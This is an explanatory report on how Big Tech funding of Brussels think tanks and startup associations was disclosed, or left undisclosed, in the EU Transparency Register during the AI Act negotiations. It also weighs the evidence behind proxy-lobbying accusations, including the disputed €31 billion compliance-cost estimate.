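# Big Tech-funded think tanks and startup groups in the EU AI Act debates

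## Who are these groups, and what must they declare in the EU lobby register?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses, places strict duties on others, and has separate rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Think tanks and associations of small firms published papers on the law, hosted debates and met lawmakers while the EU institutions negotiated it, and again when they reopened it in 2025. Some of these groups took money from companies that the law would bind, above all Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the five firms usually called "Big Tech". Groups that monitor lobbying accuse several of the recipients of acting as proxies by advancing a funder's position while appearing to speak for someone else.

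That accusation combines claims that need different evidence. Proof that the groups received money doesn't show that they hid it. Nor does a match between a think tank's position and its funder's interest show that the money caused the position, let alone changed the law. Much of what outsiders know about the money comes from one public database, the EU Transparency Register, so its rules matter for the rest of this report.

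### The organisations

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a Brussels think tank for regulated industries such as energy, telecoms and technology. Its members include companies, regulators and universities, and CERRE says it aims to inform both them and policymakers. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an older Brussels think tank, researches most areas of EU policy, and its paying members include companies. The Center for Data Innovation argues for wider use of data and AI and for light regulation of both. It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

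Allied for Startups describes itself as "the policy voice of startups in the EU and worldwide". Its members are mostly national and regional bodies that support or represent startups. For 2020 it declared EU lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 and the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*. SME Connect is a Brussels network that brings small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) together with Members of the European Parliament, largely through events.

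Three watchdogs have done most of the research into these groups' funding. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, researches and campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy and gets its money mainly from private foundation grants. LobbyControl, in Cologne, does similar work on German and EU politics and relies heavily on its members and individual donors. SOMO, an Amsterdam centre that investigates multinational companies, receives money from foundations and public sources, including Dutch government grants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also run LobbyFacts, a website that republishes register data in a more searchable form.

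The watchdogs also have political aims. In *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), LobbyControl labels the Center for Data Innovation "a Big Tech-funded think tank" and calls for "firewalls" to protect digital policymaking from the industry's lobbyists.

### The AI Act and general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. National governments in the Council added general-purpose AI to their version between late 2021 and the end of 2022. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen and delay parts of EU digital law. Its AI part has been in force since 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most duties for high-risk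 systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products, according to the European leasing federation Leaseurope (2026). Lawmakers also tightened the Act in one place, adding bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

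General-purpose AI became the main dispute because it did not fit the original design. The Commission's draft sorted systems by intended use and put most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and places it on the market, with fewer on the deployer, the firm that uses it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. One model can summarise contracts, write code and rank job applicants, and other firms build their own products on it. If a startup builds a hiring tool on a large company's model and bears all the duties, it must vouch for training data and model behaviour it cannot inspect. Placing the duties on the large company instead means it has to prepare for uses it did not choose and may never hear about.

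ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this drafting problem a political one. Large American companies made many of the leading models, and far more European firms were likely to build on them than compete with them. A rule that spared model makers could therefore shift costs to the small firms that startup groups represent. But some startups were making models themselves, and others feared that regulating model makers would leave them with fewer or more expensive models to build on. The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and pass information to the firms that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models have further duties on testing and risk.

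The digital sector's declared annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that Stieffatre reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta accounted for €10 million of the 2025 total, and Microsoft and Apple for €7 million each, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). LobbyControl's 2026 report gives a lower figure of €73 million because it counts only the sector's 23 largest spenders.

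### What a registrant must declare

The register dates from 2011, and its present rules come from the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* between Parliament, the Council and the Commission (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The rules cover activities that aim to influence EU policy or legislation, including meetings, conferences, open letters, position papers and research, so publishing studies does not exempt a think tank that wants to shape a law. An expert's answer to an EU institution's direct and specific request for data or expertise does not count as lobbying under these rules.

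Registration is legally voluntary but necessary in practice, because each institution refuses certain kinds of access to unregistered organisations. For instance, Commissioners may meet only registered lobbyists, and speakers at Parliament's public hearings must also be registered.

Each registrant chooses one of three types of interest, and this choice settles what it must disclose about money:

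- its own interests or its members' collective interests, the usual choice for companies and trade associations
- the interests of clients, for consultancies and law firms
- non-commercial interests, for charities, research institutes and the like

A registrant also picks a descriptive label, such as "think tank", but the label has no effect on the financial questions. Under the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, think tanks normally count as non-commercial, though officials can decide otherwise where a commercial element is decisive. An association that represents profit-making firms counts as commercial even if national law treats it as a non-profit. So does an association of such associations, which Allied for Startups seems to be. If a think tank with many corporate members promotes their collective interests, it counts as non-commercial only if at least half of its members are non-commercial.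 If it pursues its own research mission, its classification depends on the purpose of the think tank itself.

A company or trade association estimates its annual EU lobbying costs and selects a bracket, from under €10,000 up to €10 million or more. It names the lobbying firms it hires and how much it paid each one. It does not have to declare where its income comes from, apart from EU grants. Consultancies list their clients and the revenue from each one.

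A non-commercial registrant declares its total budget and its main kinds of income, such as public funding, donations or members' contributions. It must name a contributor and state the amount only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of its total budget. In the guidelines' example, an organisation with a budget of €100,000 must declare a €15,000 gift, but one with a budget of €1 million need not. Gifts from the same donor in one year count as one contribution.

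Before the 2021 agreement, every registrant had to estimate its lobbying costs. The campaigners behind LobbyFacts regretted, on their page for the *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)*, that think tanks and NGOs no longer have to give that figure. The register instead shows a think tank's total budget and the names of its very largest donors, but not how much it spends on influencing EU policy. A well-financed institute may have no donor large enough to be named.

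### One gift in three entries

A hypothetical technology company gives €100,000 each to a think tank and a startup association. The think tank has a budget of €2 million, so its threshold for naming donors is €200,000 and it does not have to name the company. If its budget were €800,000, the threshold would be €80,000 and it would have to declare the company's name and the amount. The startup association has an income of €400,000 and spends €250,000 on lobbying. The gift makes up a quarter of its income, but its financial declaration has no field for reporting it.

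| Entry | Financial section | Membership and affiliation section |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank, budget €2 million | Total budget and kinds of income; no donor name, no amount | The company, if it is a member or affiliated sponsor |
| Think tank, budget €800,000 | Total budget, the company's name, €100,000 | The company, if it is a member or affiliated sponsor |
| Startup association | Lobbying costs of €200,000–299,999; nothing about the gift | The company, if it is a member or affiliated sponsor |
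| Technology company, lobbying costs €5.2 million | Lobbying costs of €5,000,000–5,499,999 | The names of both recipients, without amounts |

Under the current guidelines, a registrant uses the membership section to list the associations it belongs to and any other body that it sponsors or contributes to "in the context of covered activities", which means lobbying. No 10% threshold applies, so the company should name both recipients, however small the gift, unless it believes it was paying for something other than lobbying. Recipients should disclose sponsorship that is likely to imply coordinated lobbying, but deciding what meets that test is largely left to their judgement.

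A company counts membership fees towards its lobbying costs only in proportion to the association's own lobbying. If the €100,000 were a fee and the association spent 60% of its time on lobbying, the company would add €60,000 to its total. Because the total is declared as a range €500,000 wide, readers could not identify the €60,000 within it.

Ten companies could each give the larger think tank €200,000, covering its entire budget between them, and its financial section would not have to name any of them, because the naming rule applies only to shares above 10%. For a think tank of any size, then, the donor's entry may be the only one that has to disclose the tie. Comparing donors' entries with think tanks' entries is the obvious way to look for gaps.

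### Who checks the entries

Registrants supply the information themselves and are responsible for its accuracy. A joint secretariat, with staff from Parliament, the Council and the Commission, screens new applications and checks some existing entries. Anyone can submit a complaint to it, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint mainly concerns incomplete or inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within that time, the secretariat closes the case and the registrant stays on the register. An organisation that left out a funder can therefore avoid a formal penalty by adding the name after someone complains.

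Complaints of this kind predate the AI Act. In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the European Privacy Association, which had registered as a think tank without disclosing its members or funders. The association then listed Google, Yahoo and Microsoft as members and Facebook as a funder, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Thinking allowed?* (2016).

The secretariat can remove an organisation from the register for an unresolved breach, publish the measure and bar the organisation from registering again for up to two years. It cannot impose fines, because the 2021 agreement binds the three institutions, not lobbyists. Germany, by contrast, can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for intentionally violating its register law.

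In a 2024 special report, the European Court of Auditors judged the register's framework broadly consistent with international principles and its information useful, but found weak enforcement and unreliable data. Of 3,529 registrants in the category for NGOs, platforms and networks, 1,207 had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests, and so did not disclose their funding. The auditors treated this as a risk of concealment rather than proof of it, since some of those networks may well have chosen the correct interest type. They found no evidence that the register's secretariat had systematically checked such choices for organisations that registered before the 2021 rules.

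Enforcement was limited in other ways. The secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022 for more than 12,000 registrants. Between 2019 and 2022 it removed an average of 990 a year after data checks or missed updates, but the auditors counted only six removals that followed complaints and investigations. According to the auditors' press text, republished by CDE Almería, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, had also found that the secretariat's failure to carry out meaningful investigations was maladministration.

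Some rules have changed since the audit, most of them about access. The auditors had criticised the Commission for barring only its top officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists. That rule now applies to all Commission managers, according to the secretariat officials Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025) in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. Parliament introduced new rules on its own managers' meetings from 1 September 2025, the transparency group The Good Lobby (2025) reported. The auditors had also faulted the secretariat for having no written rules of procedure. It now has them, and the Transparency Register website listed them among its new documents in August 2026.

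The secretariat's checks have been less steady. The auditors wanted it to check every registrant at least once every three years, or about 4,000 of the 12,000 entries a year. Navarro and colleagues reported 4,441 checks of existing entries in 2024, but a little over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November. In that same part of 2025, the secretariat also carried out more than 6,000 checks of new applications.

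The agreement that sets the disclosure rules came up for review in 2025. That June, national delegations concluded that the register worked well and that there was "no need to revise" the agreement, according to the Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025). LobbyControl disagrees, and its 2026 report includes a call for a legally binding register with real sanctions. It also criticises the quality of the data, which may overstate spending as well as understate it. Among 189 corporate registrants that declared at least €1 million, LobbyControl found 16 whose figures looked implausibly high.

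## Which Big Tech ties were declared, and which were left out?

In August 2021, four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the technology industry's lobbying in Brussels. It used register entries to identify 612 companies and associations that lobbied on digital policy, then looked at which think tanks and policy groups had ties to the ten companies that spent most. Its main subject was the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on large online platforms that the EU institutions were then debating. But the groups it listed included CERRE, CEPS and the Center for Data Innovation, which also took part in the debate on the AI Act.

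Researchers counted 14 think tanks and other policy groups with close ties to Big Tech, a category broad enough to include the European Youth Forum. Google had ties to 19 think tanks, while Huawei declared three. CERRE was among the groups with the most links, with ties to eight of the ten companies studied: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Huawei, Qualcomm and Vodafone.

These figures show that ties existed but not how large they were. The links come from memberships that the ten companies declared, so each could mean a modest annual fee or a large sponsorship. The spending totals are conservative because they use the lower end of each bracket in the register. The 14 groups together declared €2.29 million in lobbying costs, but only part of that concerned digital policy.

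Many of these ties had only recently become public. Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook added think tanks to their entries after the two watchdogs publicly pressured them in 2020. LobbyControl had sent an open letter to Google's chief executive and its top EU lobbyist. The entries were still incomplete, and researchers have since found different kinds of gaps. A company may leave a recipient out of its entry, a recipient may not name the company, or a group may misstate its own budget. A wrong budget does not hide the funders, and a company's omission matters less if the recipient names the company.

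### Companies that left out recipients

In 2021 Amazon declared ties to three think tanks: CERRE, the European Policy Centre (EPC) and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which works on data policy. Bank and colleagues found that it had left out ITIF, the Washington parent of the Center for Data Innovation, although ITIF listed Amazon as a supporter. They argued that Amazon should have declared this tie. But the tie was indirect, and ITIF's list doesn't show whether any of Amazon's money paid for work in Brussels.

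More companies had left out CIPL. CIPL listed nine of the ten biggest spenders, all except Intel, as "members and project participants", but six of them did not mention it in their own entries: Apple, Microsoft, Huawei, IBM, Qualcomm and Vodafone. Because the label combines members with project participants, some of the six may have joined only a single project. The study's chart of 14 groups also omits CIPL, although CIPL's list shows ties to more of the ten companies than CERRE had, so the count of 14 is a minimum.

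Amazon's entry had grown by the time SOMO published *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*. The company then declared more than 60 business associations and 15 think tanks and forums, but SOMO found that it had still left out CEPS and the Centre for European Reform (CER), another think tank on EU policy. In December 2023 SOMO, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the register secretariat, alleging that Amazon had also understated its lobbying costs for years.

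Citing a letter from the secretariat, Kroet (2024) reported in *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* that Amazon had raised its declared spending from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million in spring 2024, and later to €5 million. The secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its relationships with CEPS and CER. Two consultancies, Telage and Leading Edge, added Amazon to their client lists. Amazon answered that it works with trade associations and think tanks and updates its entry "in line with the guidelines".

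This is the strongest evidence that a technology company left out think tanks it should have declared, because the secretariat asked for the missing names. It is weaker evidence that the think tanks were secretive. CER's *Corporate members* now lists Amazon, as Amazon UK Services Ltd. The register entry that the watchdogs examined in 2021 belonged to a Luxembourg company, Amazon Europe Core. In a large group, one subsidiary may overlook what another pays, but the secretariat still wanted this tie declared.

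How strictly the secretariat polices such omissions depends on what it counts as an affiliation. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints*, of February 2024, criticised its interpretation as too narrow. The case concerned a consultancy and an association that campaigned against Nutri-Score food labels, not technology companies. The same person had founded and managed both, but the secretariat had decided that they were not affiliated, because only an individual connected them. Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly held that the term should cover any "clear and relevant relationship" between registrants. She also wanted the secretariat to check doubtful answers against independent sources. A company's regular funding of a think tank that lobbies would meet her test.

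### Recipients that did not name their funders

For a long time the Center for Data Innovation did not name its funders. According to Bank and colleagues, it named them only after Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl publicly questioned its ties to Big Tech. Most were companies and their lobby groups, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Even then, the list was on the website of the parent institute, ITIF. The Center's own website and policy papers did not mention the funders, so an official who received a paper would have had to look up ITIF to learn who they were.

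Associations that speak for small firms also drew complaints. In 2022 three Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained of covert and misleading lobbying in the debate on the Digital Services Act. In July 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl filed a complaint against ACT, The App Association, which says it represents app developers. They accused ACT of hiding its membership and misleading lawmakers about whose interests it served, and asked the secretariat to ban it from the register. Corporate Europe Observatory's announcement, *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group*, also mentions the MEPs' complaints but gives no outcome for them.

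The evidence of Apple's role in ACT is strong because ACT confirmed it. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, reports that ACT acknowledged in 2023, after repeated questions from LobbyControl, that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple. A ban does not seem to have followed quickly, since in 2024 Silva and colleagues still gave an EU lobbying budget of €100,000 to €199,999 for ACT.

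It is less clear whether ACT broke a rule by not declaring Apple's share, since the register does not require trade associations to name their funders. Verena Leyendecker of LobbyControl called for such a requirement when the watchdogs announced their complaint. The watchdogs' stronger point was about membership and representation. ACT presented itself to lawmakers as the voice of app developers, and Apple's share of its budget was relevant to how lawmakers should judge that claim.

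### What the groups publish now

Groups can publish more than the register requires, and practice varies widely. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026) surveyed the sector for the French government's High Commission for Strategy and Planning. It found that some institutes, such as the economic think tank Bruegel, publish each donor's name and contribution in their annual reports, while others "prefer to remain vague".

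CERRE's website has a page for its members. In its 2021 transparency policy, CERRE said about 40% of its revenue came from membership fees and about 60% from project funding. It also disclosed a €25,000 donation that year from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, so not all of its technology money came from the largest firms. Blum identified 29 CERRE funders. If they all paid the same amount, each would provide 3% to 4% of the total, below the 10% at which the register requires donors to be named. Silva and colleagues reported that CERRE received money from all six companies whose compliance with the Digital Markets Act they examined: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

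CEPS depends less on companies. Blum put its budget at €6.2 million a year and found it relied heavily on EU institutions, which often tie their money to particular projects. CEPS says its funding also includes corporate and institutional memberships, foundation grants and conference fees, and that it has about 170 members. Blum counted only 42 funders, so he probably left out many that pay ordinary membership fees. CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has separate sections on finances and membership. CEPS would have to name a company and its payment in the register's financial section only if the company gave it more than €620,000 in a year.

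Allied for Startups named its corporate backers earlier than the Center for Data Innovation did. Bank and colleagues took the names of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Pinterest from the association's website in 2021. The size of the payments and what the companies received in return remained unclear. Allied for Startups did not answer LobbyControl's questions about its collaboration with Google. SOMO later listed Amazon among the association's sponsors, also without giving an amount.

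Other Brussels groups disclose more detail. CER lists its corporate donors in bands, with Google below 29K and Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft at 30–50K, but it gives no currency and keeps one donor anonymous. According to Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026), Google contributed between €101,000 and €250,000 to the think tank's projects, on top of any membership fee. The Chinese mission to the EU was in the same band, and the European Commission was one band higher. EPC reports €986,031 in membership fees for 2025 and €3.3 million in contributions to its programmes, and it lists every contribution above €3,000. With an income of about €5.8 million, it would only have to name donors in the register if they gave more than roughly €580,000.

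### Budgets that were wrong

In October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) announced that Allied for Startups had under-reported its lobbying budget "for years" and that the register had forced it to correct its entry after a complaint from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. The announcement did not give the old or new figure or include an explanation from Allied for Startups. In its reply to a later Corporate Europe Observatory report, Allied for Startups (2026) defended its position on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law.

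The association's figures for 2020 might have attracted attention because it declared three full-time posts but lobbying costs below €200,000. That is less than €67,000 per post, including salary, office and travel, which is possible but low for Brussels. Four of its people also held passes to the European Parliament, and it had nine recorded meetings with the Commission, according to LobbyFacts. The correction shows that Allied for Startups had understated its lobbying spending, but not which companies supplied the money.

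The watchdogs raised a similar doubt about ACT's budget. According to Belgian accounts, the group spent €378,000 in total in 2022, about two to four times its declared lobbying costs. Silva and colleagues thought the declared figure "may well be an underestimation". But associations also spend money on work besides lobbying, so the gap alone doesn't prove an error.

Mistakes in the register are common, and many make budgets look larger than they are. In February 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about 28 entries with figures they thought were too low or too high. As a result, 17 registrants changed their figures, the secretariat removed seven entries, and four registrants confirmed that theirs were correct, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. The campaigners estimated that the upward corrections came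 to €2.45 million and the downward ones to €23.1 million. The removed entries had accounted for another €22.2 million.

Nestlé had understated its spending by an estimated €850,000 and the software company Oracle by around €100,000, but increases made up only about 5% of the changes by value. One of the removed registrants, a body that helps businesses around Charleroi in Belgium, had declared a lobbying budget of up to €2 million but had no Parliament passes or recorded lobbying meetings. The watchdogs had picked these 28 entries because they looked wrong, so the results can't give an error rate for the whole register. They do show that a false budget can come from confusion about the form as well as from a wish to look small. The case against Allied for Startups is stronger than it would be for a single error, because the alleged error ran in the same direction for years, but the announcement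 offered no evidence of intent.

### The watchdogs' own correction

In March 2024, the Commission held public workshops to test whether the largest platforms were complying with the Digital Markets Act. Nearly 4,000 people registered, and the Commission asked them to state any affiliation with those companies. In a watchdog study that relied on incomplete official data, Silva and colleagues matched the registrants against funding and client records. They found that one in five had a link to the platforms through a law firm, consultancy, trade association or think tank. Including the companies' own employees, the share was 26%.

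The authors also concluded that most of these people had hidden their links, and the article's subtitle refers to "undisclosed affiliations". They relied on documents that the Commission had released to them, but learned after publication that these omitted the affiliation details of most participants. In December 2024, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology firms, proved that it had declared its ties to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. The authors removed the passage about it and added a notice that many registrants had disclosed their links. They maintained that their conclusions were "still accurate".

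That defence holds for the count of ties, which came from other records, but not for the claim of concealment. The article still states that none of the think tanks' participants disclosed an affiliation, and it lists Allied for Startups among the associations that failed to do so. Both statements are about what people wrote on the registration form, which can't be determined from the documents the Commission first released.

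### How much of the money is American, and how much is corporate?

The largest estimate of outside money in Brussels think tanks comes from the investigative outlet Follow the Money. Its journalists Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova found in *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking* that the city's most influential think tanks received a third of their funding from American sources. That was at least €115 million of about €350 million, according to The Good Lobby's summary in *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* (2025).

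Most of this money came from donors other than Big Tech. Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave more than €7 million in 2023. If the larger totals cover the same year, the three companies supplied about 6% of the American money and 2% of all the funding. The other American donors included foundations, such as Bill Gates's, which often pay for work on subjects that have little to do with digital regulation.

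The €115 million also depends on which organisations count as Brussels think tanks. Blum attributes the figure largely to well-funded American institutes such as Carnegie, the German Marshall Fund and the Atlantic Council. The first two have Brussels offices, but he says the Atlantic Council has only dealings with the city and no permanent presence there. He left such institutes out and examined 21 think tanks that work mainly on European policy and have budgets above €500,000. For 2024 he found about €4 million in American funding, still at least four times the amount from French sources.

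Technology companies matter much more in this smaller group. Google was the largest private donor, at about €1 million a year. Blum estimated that the ten leading American technology companies gave at least twice as much as all French donors, public and private. He put the French total at €1 million or more, so the ten companies would have given at least €2 million, around half of the American money he could trace. He counted only contributions he could confirm and excluded institutes whose funding was too opaque or that he judged to be acting for private interests. The Center for Data Innovation is not in his sample.

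## What did the funded think tanks say about the AI Act?

Whether a think tank followed its funders depends partly on what the funders wanted. Google and Microsoft both opposed placing high-risk duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed applying several of those duties to general-purpose AI itself. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report, quotes documents in which Google complained to the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of such systems. In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the duties should fall on whichever company adapts a model to a high-risk use. Microsoft wrote to the next Council presidency that autumn that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI,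 arguing that a developer can't meet the high-risk rules without knowing what its tool will be used for.

Others, including the employers' federation BusinessEurope and the US government, made similar objections, so a think tank could agree with Google on this point without having taken the idea from it.

### CEPS and the expert group

In 2018 the Commission appointed a high-level expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policies and investments. Its members included Andrea Renda, a senior research fellow at the think tank CEPS. Throughout his time in the group he also held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, a postgraduate school for EU studies, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). At CEPS he chaired a task force on AI that included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which each paid the think tank €15,000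 a year as corporate members. CEPS then led the study behind the Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act.

Schyns argues that ties like these create conflicts of interest for people who advise on regulation. Renda told EUobserver that neither post had interfered with his work in the group. He said he had applied for the chair in the normal way, and that Google had not helped select him or ever interfered in his activities. "I really do not take sides with any private or public power," he said.

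Renda and his critics agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as a conflict of interest. Outsiders can't see whether money has affected someone's judgement, so conflict-of-interest rules apply to the position a person holds as well as to what they do. Renda's reply addresses only what he did. But his critics have not produced an example of him pressing Google's case in the group. The episodes of pressure that EUobserver describes involve other people. Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text, and other members refused. Industry representatives threatened to leave if the guidelines called any use of AI "non-negotiable", and the word was removed.

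*Google Chair's Inaugural Lecture Discusses a Google Priority*, by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identifies one match with Google's views. In his first lecture in the post, Renda doubted that developers of self-driving cars should face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when they were not at fault. This match concerns a different question, and it does not show whether he held that view before taking the post.

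The Commission scrutinised the declarations of interests from experts who applied in a personal capacity, according to an account republished by IEU Monitoring. It refused to release them, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check what Renda declared.

Critics also disagree about how much of the group came from industry. EUobserver counted 26 business representatives among 56 members, alongside 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. Schyns wrote that nearly half of 52 experts represented businesses. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* says that 37 of 56 members represented the technology industry. That is hard to reconcile with EUobserver's count, in which only 26 members represented businesses of any kind, including firms such as Airbus and BMW.

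### What CEPS recommended

The cost study appeared in 2021. In it, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked for the Commission with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They imagined a typical AI product that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated what five planned requirements would add:

- training data: €2,763
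- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. They assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and that firms would do some of the required work even without a law. On that basis, they expected compliance to cost the EU economy between €347 million and €726 million in 2025.

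Leaving out external lawyers and consultants kept their estimate low, as did valuing staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their own workshop thought too little for AI specialists. They also found strong evidence that some uses of AI can significantly affect every fundamental right in the EU's Charter. Neither the cost estimate nor the account of the risks would have given a company much help in arguing for a lighter law.

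CEPS's work on general-purpose AI is closer to the companies' position on some points than on others. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, helped pay for *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022). Engler and Renda agreed with Google that a model maker cannot foresee every use, and that assessing each one in advance might be impossible. They preferred "soft commitments", under which model makers would have to state which uses they had in mind when they built the model, and could sign a voluntary code of conduct.

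But Engler and Renda rejected leaving model makers out of the Act. They warned that an exemption might lead companies to design their products to avoid the Act's duties and pass them to downstream firms. They were especially worried about models that customers can use only over the internet, by sending in data and receiving an answer. A firm that builds on such a model has no copy to examine and must pay for each test. They wanted the Act to discourage this arrangement for high-risk uses. Lawmakers could require the model maker to cooperate with the downstream firm, including after the product is on sale, or encourage it to hand over the model with full documentation.

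OpenAI sold access to its models this way, and Microsoft was its largest investor. A CEPS researcher's recommendation on this point would have hurt the business of a CEPS member.

### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, in which Mueller (2021) claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%.

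His data came from the CEPS study. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a rebuttal CEPS published in September, explains how he probably reached the total. The study included two forecasts of AI investment in the EU. The higher one rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, adding up to about €182 billion over the five years. Multiplying that by 17% gives €31 billion.

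The multiplication treats every euro spent on AI as spending on a high-risk system, and every firm as starting from nothing. The CEPS authors objected to both assumptions. Most of the Act's costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of the total. And firms already do some of what the law demands, such as checking that their systems are accurate. Adding up the annual figures in the study shows how much each assumption matters:

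| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system bears the full 17% | €31.3 billion |
| Only 10% of systems are high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| Firms already do part of the work | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk systems also need an outside check before sale | €4.4 billion |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it includes a cost that the €31 billion leaves out. Its estimate is about a seventh of Mueller's figure, even with the higher investment forecast.

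In comments that appear in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his work by saying, "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk." He was right that the 10% was an assumption, and the CEPS team accepted that researchers could challenge it. But a different fraction does not support his headline figure. According to the rebuttal, Mueller's own paper put about 35% of sectors, by value, in the high-risk category, and 35% of the €31.3 billion is about €11 billion. Even that is probably too high, because the draft Act listed particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

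Mueller also said that his figure included the cost of a quality management system, a set of internal procedures that can cost a firm hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI already have one, and that including it would be "misleading". The €31 billion doesn't seem to depend on this cost, because the simple multiplication produces the same total without it.

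In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also claimed that a "typical" small or mid-sized enterprise that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS researchers called this too high and suspected him of adding two of their numbers, €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and €71,400 a year for running it. This complaint is weaker, because Renda and colleagues had added the same numbers themselves. They gave a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no existing quality management system. Mueller's mistake was to present the top of that range as the risk facing a typical firm. The requirement applies to firms that provide high-risk systems, not to those that only use them. A provider with 50 employees that already had quality procedures would pay roughly €159,000 to €202,000 in the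 first year, which is still a serious expense for a small company.

The claim about investment had the least support. Its figure appears to be the same 17%, rounded up, but a higher cost is not the same as lost investment, because firms can raise prices, accept lower profits or move to uses that the Act doesn't regulate. ITIF itself listed discouraged investment in European startups among the effects the analysis had left out.

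The Commission called the estimate "flawed", and the Center for Data Innovation stood by it, Tech Monitor reported. Neither side's forecast has been properly tested, because both covered the years to 2025 and the Digital Omnibus delayed the first high-risk duties until December 2027.

Google, Facebook and Microsoft gave money to both think tanks. One published a figure that helped opponents of the law, and the other, CEPS, publicly rebutted it. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the proxy charge, that funding determines a think tank's conclusions. It isn't a clean test, though, because the CEPS researchers were defending their own study, which they had done for the Commission. The Commission had proposed the law and stood to gain from a modest estimate of its cost.

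### What the funding argument can show

When SOMO asked about its funding, ITIF, the parent of the Center for Data Innovation, called the suggestion that money shaped its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It accused SOMO of an "ad hominem attack" that evaded the substance of ITIF's work. ITIF said that it would have reached the same conclusions without technology companies' support, and that it has at times criticised those companies or backed reforms they disliked.

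ITIF is right on the narrow point that a think tank's funding can't show that a calculation is wrong. CEPS criticized the €31 billion estimate in detail without mentioning who paid for it.

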